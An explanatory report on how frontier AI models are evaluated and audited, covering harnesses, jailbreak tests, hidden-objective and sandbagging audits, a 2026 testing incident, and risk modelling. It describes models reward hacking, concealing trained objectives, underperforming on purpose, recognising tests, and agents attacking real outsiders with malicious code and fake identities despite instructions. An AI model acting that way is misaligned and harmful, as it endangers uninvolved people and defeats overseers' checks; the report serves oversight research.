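The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, begins with automated tests. Some are sets of open-ended questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking guide written by experts. Others are long tasks for agents. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, an agent must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of data called the flag. Software can score this easily, since the agent either finds the flag or doesn't.

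AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If the results are worrying, staff spend a week or two improving the prompts and tools by hand and studying individual successes and failures. If they find a big jump in capability, experts spend several weeks red-teaming the model, and AISI may also run an uplift study. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because they do not mirror real use. It also did not know how often the quick tests would miss a danger that the slower ones would catch. This is a serious gap because the quick tests determine whether the slower ones are run.

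Auditors have to keep their tasks private, partly because an agent with a web browser could look up published answers. The score will also be too high if auditors spend a week finding the prompts that work best on 50 tasks and then report the score on those same 50. AISI therefore develops its prompts on one set of tasks and scores the model on another.

A model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities is harder to interpret than a success. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind any claim that a poor score means a model is safe. The evaluators must have thought of every way the model could cause harm. The test must require only what the real harm requires, or a model could fail it and still cause the harm. Finally, the evaluators must have brought out the model's full ability.

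Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since testers can have better access to the model than a criminal would. They don't yet see a way to justify them for a model acting by itself, because it might find a method that no human would consider. They want regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions, but the list of assumptions can be useful even to readers who reject that proposal.

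### How the software around a model changes its score

Bringing out a model's full ability has become harder now that models work as agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the word "harness" for the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that surround a model in a test. A model that never finishes a long task in a simple harness may finish it in one that saves its progress and retries failed steps. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyberattack exercises when the harness used compaction, which condenses the record of earlier work while keeping the important parts. An auditor who tested the same weights without compaction would have reported a weaker model.

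Results also depend on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model is allowed to process. When AISI raised the limit on a cyberattack exercise from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. OpenAI wants testers to describe such a score as a lower bound on the model's capability. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt at a break-in costs $50, for example, then even with a 2% success rate an attacker could expect to pay only about $2,500 per successful break-in.

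The right harness depends on the claim being tested. To find out the most a model can do, testers should use the best setup that a capable user could reasonably build. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and choose the harness or set of harnesses in advance. METR does this when it measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. When METR changed its tasks and test software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup.

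OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding agent, which is sensible because many customers use the models that way. OpenAI also suggests the open-source version of Codex as a fixed harness for comparing different companies' models. Auditors should be more careful about that suggestion, since OpenAI's models may be unusually well suited to Codex.

### Whether a test measures what it names

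AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on Cooling Tower, a simulated network built to test attacks on industrial equipment. The model failed to complete it, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the part of the network that contained ordinary IT systems. The test therefore revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to protect ecological validity, which is how closely the test resembles real conditions.

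Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The lower figure better reflects how much useful work the model can do, but an auditor should report the cheating too, because it is evidence of how the model tends to behave.

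Refusals and broken tasks make a model look less capable than it is. A model that refuses 40 of 100 dangerous questions and answers the other 60 correctly will score 60%, even if it could answer all 100 correctly. No model can solve a task if a necessary file is missing. The total score doesn't reveal either problem, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples of the model's work in every assessment.

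### Attacking the model and its safeguards

AISI's red-teamers work in two ways. They may take a set scenario, such as a particular crime, and find out how much the model helps with each step. Or they may start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Both methods produce detailed findings, but their coverage is limited because the work is slow and testers usually try each scenario once.

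OpenAI also invites specialists to use a model without attacking its safeguards. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the specialists worked through their own biological scenarios with a helpful-only model, then scored how much it would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI used the scores as one input to its release decisions. The novice scores are expert opinions, so they cannot replace an uplift study with actual novices.

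In a safeguard test, the testers try to get past the filters and refusals to reach a dangerous capability. The result depends heavily on their skill. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. They built a custom harness to apply it. If they had tried only simple prompts and failed, they could have concluded only that the safeguards resisted simple prompts. OpenAI also warns that testers with far more resources than any likely attacker can make a weakness look worse than it is.

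### What a clean result proves

In the earlier malware example, 300 requests produced no working malware, a result that would have only about a 5% chance if the true failure rate were 1%. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate. For *n* independent trials with no failures, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A failure rate of 1% would mean about 100,000 failures in 10 million similar uses. The true number could also be zero, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. Testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million. Even then, the rate would not show how much harm the failures would do.

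Even the 1% bound may be too low. If the testers wrote 30 basic requests and reworded each one ten times, the model may respond to all ten versions the same way. The test then has closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and with 30 the bound is about 9.5%. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound for 300 independent trials doubles to about 2%. The bound also holds only if the requests are a fair sample of the uses the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about.

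Random test prompts do not represent the requests of attackers, who look for phrasings that work, learn from each refusal and may share a success with thousands of others. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 gets past the model's safeguards. A test with 300 random phrasings will probably find nothing. An attacker who tries 1,000 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. The failure rate among attackers' requests could soon be far above 1%. A claim that a system resists attackers therefore needs evidence from testers who tried as hard to break it as a real attacker would.

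### Searching for a hidden objective

Finding a problem that nobody has described to the testers is harder than the tests covered so far, where they knew what failure looks like. Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The researchers gave a model an objective involving reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams with different access to the model investigated it, and three found the objective.

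It is encouraging that most of the teams succeeded even though the model had been trained in concealment. But the game included no models without a problem to find, so it could not show how often auditors would report one that wasn't there. The game is also hard to repeat, because people who know the answer cannot play again.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so they could repeat the audit as often as they liked. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with public weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each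 run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This black-box tool used a second model to write many varied texts for the target model to continue. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. The models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

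This weakens the case for white-box access less than it seems to, because the agent often made poor use of good evidence, and a better investigator might get more from the same tools. One white-box tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations down into recognisable concepts. When the agent investigated a model that was secretly biased against AI regulation, the autoencoder identified concepts such as AI governance, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With either of two black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. With a model that cheated on impossible coding problems, the autoencoder identified competitive programming, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

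Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor who made nine false accusations and one correct one would not have done a good job.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which false accusations did count against the auditors. One team trained five models, two to deliberately underperform on some tests and three to behave in odd but harmless ways. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. It classified only one correctly, because it missed one underperforming model and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

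Training was still the most effective method. After training on a single correct answer from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full level. Harmless models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to decide whether somebody hid a model's abilities, but it hardly matters to one who only wants to know what the model can do.

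Taylor and colleagues built sandbagging into their models directly, and training might work less well on a model that underperforms to pursue its own goals. They also had too few models to estimate how often auditors would detect sandbagging.

Tests of a released model have been somewhat more reassuring. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 information suggesting that high scores might cause its developer to erase some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. OpenAI accepts that this complicates the result. The model might have answered honestly only because it suspected a test.

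### The UK test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI discovered that some agents in one of its own tests had targeted strangers on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, a capture-the-flag exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

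In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The actions began on 25 July, but AISI noticed only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the source of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

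AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Both were common practice. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had all the information they needed.

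The same choices made the test both informative and dangerous, and the people at risk had not agreed to take part. Evaluators cannot rely on the model to act safely, since its behaviour is what they are testing. AISI (2026) now insists that test environments prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute is adding software that can block actions during a run and finer controls on internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

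### Repeating the incident in a simulation

Measuring how often models would repeat what happened in the incident requires a propensity test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated cyber challenges. Another model generated the responses from every website and tool, so nothing the agents did could reach the real internet. The researchers counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and read the models' reasoning to find out why they did not try in other cases.

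| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
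| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both got perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties. A more capable model with the same tendencies might well have gone ahead.

The score for Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret for a different reason. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, while Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test.

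A model's suspicion that a test is simulated can also make it look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated. It might have attacked less often if it had believed the targets were real. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI had already found in a pre-release test that Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models.

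Still, auditors should not dismiss an attack because the model called its target fake. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that incident in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Asking a model how it would behave therefore cannot replace observing its behavior.

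### Checking the company's own work

Auditors can also rerun a developer's tests. If they use the same version and settings and get a very different score, the developer may have made a mistake or reported only its best run. If the scores match, the auditors have confirmed the score but haven't shown that the test was a good choice. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own metrics and criteria.

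Some tests require computing power and expertise that few outside groups have, so auditors may review the developer's methods and results instead of repeating the tests. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate the worst that a malicious user could make them do, and it had outsiders review this work. It changed the process in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others. A review like this can catch a flawed design, but the reviewers have to trust that the developer ran the tests as described.

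Logs can reveal events that no test would reproduce, but only if the search covers the right logs. After its models got into outside companies' systems during cyber tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case. The company discovered these transcripts only while gathering material for METR.

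Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found no other cases as serious. This is good evidence, but it depends on the scan not having missed serious cases among the other 472 million or so transcripts, which Claude didn't review. It is also significant that Anthropic found the gap in its own search while preparing for an outside review.

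Interviews can help explain why a record is incomplete or why nobody acted on it. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. An auditor might ask two engineers separately when they first learned that a test had internet access, then compare their answers with dated messages. If the accounts conflict, the auditor has a reason to investigate further but does not yet know who is right.

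### What a report must disclose

Readers can judge a test only if they know how the testers ran it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025.

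At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example test question, a full account of how the testers had elicited the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have proved the developer's conclusions wrong.

Such omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers recommend a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have missed the improvement.

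Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder format of the virology test than Gemini did.

Developers have good reasons to keep most of their test questions private, but one example, with any hazardous parts removed, would usually be enough for readers. Under STREAM, developers can also provide an outsider's confirmation in place of sensitive details, which gives auditors a useful role. But STREAM covers only how developers report benchmarks, not red-teaming or uplift studies, and a developer could meet every criterion while describing a poor test in detail.

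For tests of agents, OpenAI also wants testers to report the harness, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, the token budget and the cost. It wants them to explain how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, leaked answers, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

A statement of what would prove developers wrong is the missing item that would be easiest for them to add. A developer testing its malware claim could write down, before the first request, that it would withdraw the claim if one program in 300 worked. An auditor could then check the date on that statement and count the working programs.

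## How is evidence turned into a judgment about risk?

If one of the 300 malware requests works, the developer's claim is false, but the model may still be safe enough to sell. Someone has to judge how much harm the model could do and how much is acceptable. AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their own safety policies require stronger safeguards. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, specialists also estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be. They may write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

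### Deciding by thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage assessment. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test them and decide whether the remaining, or residual, risk is acceptable. This decision leaves a lot of room for judgment because it depends on how the company will deploy the model and on "the broader risk landscape".

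The capability stage also involves judgment, as Anthropic's decisions on biological risk show. The *System Card* (2026) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new type, so that a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

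Anthropic isn't certain that its recent models have crossed CB-1, but treats them as if they had. It screens requests in real time, pays people who report jailbreaks and protects the weights against theft. It judges that, with these measures in place, the catastrophic risk is low but not negligible. Treating the threshold as crossed also makes an auditor's work easier, because the auditor can skip the question of capability and assess the safeguards.

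CB-2 is harder to judge. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released one new model as two products (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Teams had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report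 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but reasonably asks what higher number would have changed it. If 15 days is too little, an outsider can't tell whether 30 would be enough. An auditor could confirm every score and still not know whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly, unless the company had written down in advance what would count as crossing it.

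The evidence on the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, was mixed. Biology experts rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. In a separate exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

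Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which sounds worryingly close to CB-2. It also noted that the specialists had spotted technical problems that the model missed. Five teams are too few to settle the question, and a plan to defend crops is quite different from a weapon. An auditor could reasonably ask for more teams, including some that work without the model.

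*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment based on public evidence, finds that Anthropic's decision depends mostly on the model's failures in exercises with people. The model did not show good strategic judgment, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical advice. Anthropic's red-teamers reported that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Anthropic's decision therefore depends partly on who the users were, so an auditor should check how Anthropic chose them.

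The threshold can also change. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026 and called the change a clarification, according to a passage from the Opus 4.8 system card that ConductAtlas reproduces. Anthropic believed its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the threshold would hold under either wording. Auditors can check this by applying both wordings to the same evidence.

A threshold also treats two nearly identical models differently if one is just above it and the other just below. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5, although it judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold. The paper proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels before them, based on how far a model removes the obstacles to making a weapon. This would make decisions like Anthropic's easier to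 predict and audit, but someone would still have to decide where each warning level starts.

### Why a high test score may not mean much harm

All of these judgments assume that test performance indicates what people could do outside the test. Hong and colleagues (February 2026) checked this assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized controlled trial in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use mid-2025 language models, and the other could use the internet but not the models.

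About 5% of the group with models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and with only nine completions in total, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the completion rate. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was significant. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped somewhat or not at all.

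Test scores from the same period would have suggested a larger effect. OpenAI's o3, released a few months before the trial, had scored twice the expert average of 22% on the harder format of the virology test. But a written test does not measure whether a novice using a model can keep cells alive, or notice that an experiment has gone wrong and ask the right question about it.

The trial is therefore good evidence against converting test scores directly into predictions of harm, but much weaker evidence that current models are safe, because models had improved a great deal by late 2026 and its participants were novices, whereas CB-2 concerns well-funded teams. Hong and colleagues published their results about half a year after the trial ended, and a developer deciding whether to release a model next month cannot wait that long. An auditor could still use such trials to check whether a developer's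 quicker tests had predicted what people managed to do.

### Estimating probability and severity

A capability threshold also leaves out the attackers, their victims and the damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' policies measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. Such a policy can require a safeguard without anyone knowing how much harm it prevents. It can also miss two capabilities that are each below their thresholds but dangerous together.

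They propose estimating the harm directly. For cyberattacks, the basic formula is

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the factors in the formula, and break the attack into the stages an attacker must complete.
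3. Estimate the damage when attackers make little or no use of AI, from past cases and security data.
4. Choose measurable indicators of how much AI might help, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by computer, drawing values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range of possible damage.

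Most of the guesswork comes in at the fifth step. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine security experts made estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover more scenarios, the researchers also used language models as simulated experts. The models' estimates of the chances of success were close to the human experts', but their estimates of the increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage were often lower. The models' estimates were also less uncertain. An auditor should therefore be wary when a developer replaces human experts with a model and gets a lower, more confident estimate.

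In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the AI available at the time than without it. No single factor explained the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and think the main benefit is that experts can find out exactly where they disagree. For example, if one expert thinks AI will double the number of attackers and another expects no change, they know what evidence to look for.

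*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) borrows from the methods used for nuclear plants and takes a coarser approach. Assessors first look for hazards among a model's capabilities, knowledge and affordances, then trace how each could lead to harm. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the probability of a harmful scenario is

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

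Assessors place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and the bands can span whole orders of magnitude. This avoids false precision, but it can hide changes that matter. For example, if the chance of success rose from 2% to 3%, it would stay within a band from 1% to 10%.

### A worked estimate

Suppose criminals make 100 ransomware attacks a year on a certain type of company. Without AI, 2% succeed, and each success does $50 million of damage. The expected loss is

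100 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year

If AI raises the success rate to 3%, the expected loss is $150 million a year, of which AI adds $50 million. If AI raises the rate only to 2.2%, the expected loss is $110 million, of which AI adds $10 million. Raising the assumed success rate by 0.8 percentage points therefore makes the estimate of AI's added loss five times as large.

The average also doesn't show how bad a year could get. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least five successes, which would cause at least $250 million of damage, is about 5% without AI. It rises to about 7% at a success rate of 2.2% and about 18% at 3%. A company that could survive two successful attacks but not five would care more about these figures than about the average.

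An auditor could check some of the inputs much more easily than others.

| Input | What an auditor could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks a year | Police reports, insurance claims, security firms' records | Victims may hide attacks or not notice failed ones |
| 2% succeed without AI | The same records, from before attackers had capable models | Missing failures make the success rate look too high |
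| 2.2% or 3% succeed with AI | Test results, uplift studies, the experts' written reasons | Whether test networks and testers resemble real companies and criminals |
| $50 million per success | Insurance payments and company accounts | A rare, huge loss could change the average |

The success rate with AI matters most here and is the hardest to check, and later data may be slow to help. Even if the rate stayed at 2%, three or more attacks would succeed in about a third of years, so one year with three successes would be weak evidence that AI had raised the rate to 3%. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to disprove than a word such as "significantly". This is true of a predicted tenfold increase, but a 50% increase could take many years to confirm.

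The calculation also assumes that AI changes only the success rate. If cheaper attacks attracted more criminals and the number of attempts rose to 150, a 3% success rate would bring the expected loss to $225 million, so AI would add $125 million instead of $50 million. But companies could use the same model to fix their security flaws, which would reduce the loss. An auditor who checked only the inputs in the table could miss both effects.

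Aviation regulators can set numerical limits because they have far more data. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, and they don't claim that their method works for diffuse effects such as labour market disruption. For now, their estimates are more useful for finding the input that most needs a better test than for enforcing a limit.

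### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case can include such estimates, but the developer must also explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer must show that it followed its safety policy and explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable.

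Safety cases became common after industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question whether checking designs against rules was enough. Their main advantage for AI is flexibility, since a developer can use whatever evidence suits a new system. That flexibility also lets the developer choose the argument that makes the system look best. METR organises such arguments around a model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm.

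Suppose a developer wants to sell a coding assistant that criminals could use for the ransomware attacks described above. The developer's objective is for the assistant to add no more than $20 million a year to the expected loss. The safety case covers one version of the assistant, running on the developer's own servers with its current filters and tools, for six months. It makes five claims.

| Claim | Developer's evidence | Where an auditor would attack |
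|---|---|---|
| We considered every type of attacker who might benefit | Interviews with four security experts | Did anyone consider a skilled gang running hundreds of copies? |
| The assistant raises the success rate from 2% to 2.2% | 20 successes in 1,000 simulated attacks without it, 22 in 1,000 with it | The sample is small, and the testers may have lacked skill or time |
| The number of attacks will stay at 100 a year | Records from the past three years | The assistant was not available in those years |
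| The filters will block most attempts to misuse it | Red-teamers found no reliable jailbreak in two weeks | Criminals will have six months and can share what works |
| Staff will block any new jailbreak within two days | A written procedure | Has anyone tried the procedure on a realistic attack? |

For the second claim, the trial is too small to show whether the assistant meets the objective. A success rate of 2.2% adds only $10 million a year, but with 1,000 attacks in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.1 to +1.5 percentage points. The top of that range would add about $73 million a year, far over the limit. To keep the interval below the 0.4 points that the limit allows, the developer would need roughly 40,000 simulated attacks in each group, assuming the success rates stayed the same.

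The auditor should also ask whether the filters were on during the simulated attacks. If they were, the 2.2% already includes their effect, and the developer cannot use the fourth claim to lower the estimate again. If they were off, the developer could argue that the real increase will be smaller, but would need good evidence about how often the filters work.

The Frontier Model Forum lists several mistakes that reviewers commonly find in such arguments. Developers treat a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, ignore results that contradict their conclusion, or underestimate attackers' capabilities. Some arguments are circular. For example, a developer might say that weak filters are acceptable because the assistant offers criminals little help, and that it offers little help because the filters stop them. The Forum also warns that reviewers who only read documents describing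 how a safeguard should work may not learn how it performs under pressure.

The whole argument can be less certain than any of its claims. If the developer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. Some safety cases include backup arguments, so that the conclusion still holds if one claim fails. Here, strong filters could compensate for an underestimate of the assistant's abilities. But the same jailbreak might defeat both the filters and the monitoring, so an auditor would have to check whether the backups can fail together.

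The developer might extend the scope to future versions by promising to stop if an updated assistant showed early signs of a dangerous skill. This would also require assuming that the signs will appear early enough to act on. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can reliably predict how much further training separates the signs from the skill, or whether the signs will appear first at all. A six-month scope that excludes further training is easier to defend. Another option, from Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, is to include a margin for expected improvements and require a new safety case once the system exceeds it.

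Their sample objective is more ambitious than the one for the coding assistant. It defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Nobody could show that a system's risk is below this limit by waiting for failures, since supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer would have to infer the risk from the system's capabilities and safeguards, and small errors in those inferences could matter more than the risk limit.

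Some of Anthropic's reasoning about the danger of misaligned models already has a similar structure. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it already knows about. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. In September, after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Raising the rating was a reasonable response to new evidence, but outsiders cannot easily judge from a verbal rating whether the change was large enough.

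Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although people who use them mostly think they do. Critics worry that a long, orderly document can reassure readers even when its argument is bad. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company review the case, preferably someone who can also test the system.

### The steps in the EU code

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice lets developers combine these methods. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models and to "systemic" risks, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm across society. A developer that follows the code takes roughly these steps:

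1. It identifies the risks. It must always consider the four that Murray and colleagues list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also looks for other risks that its model might pose.
2. It describes scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm.
3. It analyses each risk by gathering outside information, testing the model, modelling the path to harm, and estimating the harm's probability and severity.
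4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it has already defined, and leaves a safety margin for errors and future changes.
5. It decides whether to proceed. If a risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and assess the risk again before going ahead.

The developer records its reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. After releasing the model, the developer keeps monitoring it and updates the assessment when something important changes.

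The code does not require numerical estimates. A developer can describe a risk as unlikely but severe and base its acceptance criteria on capability levels similar to Anthropic's thresholds. This is sensible while the numbers are so uncertain, but it means two developers could follow every step and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. An auditor can check that each developer wrote its criteria before seeing the results, included a safety margin and followed the criteria, but checking whether the criteria were strict enough is much harder.

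### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

At present, the developer usually decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum leaves this decision to the company, and under the EU code, developers set their own acceptance criteria, although the AI Office can question them. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a decision-maker such as the company's board or a regulator accepts or rejects it.

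Developers understand their systems best, but they also profit from releasing them. If a coding assistant earns its developer $200 million a year and adds $10 million to ransomware losses, the developer gets the revenue while other companies suffer the losses. The developer may sincerely believe the release is worthwhile, but the victims, who were not consulted, might disagree.

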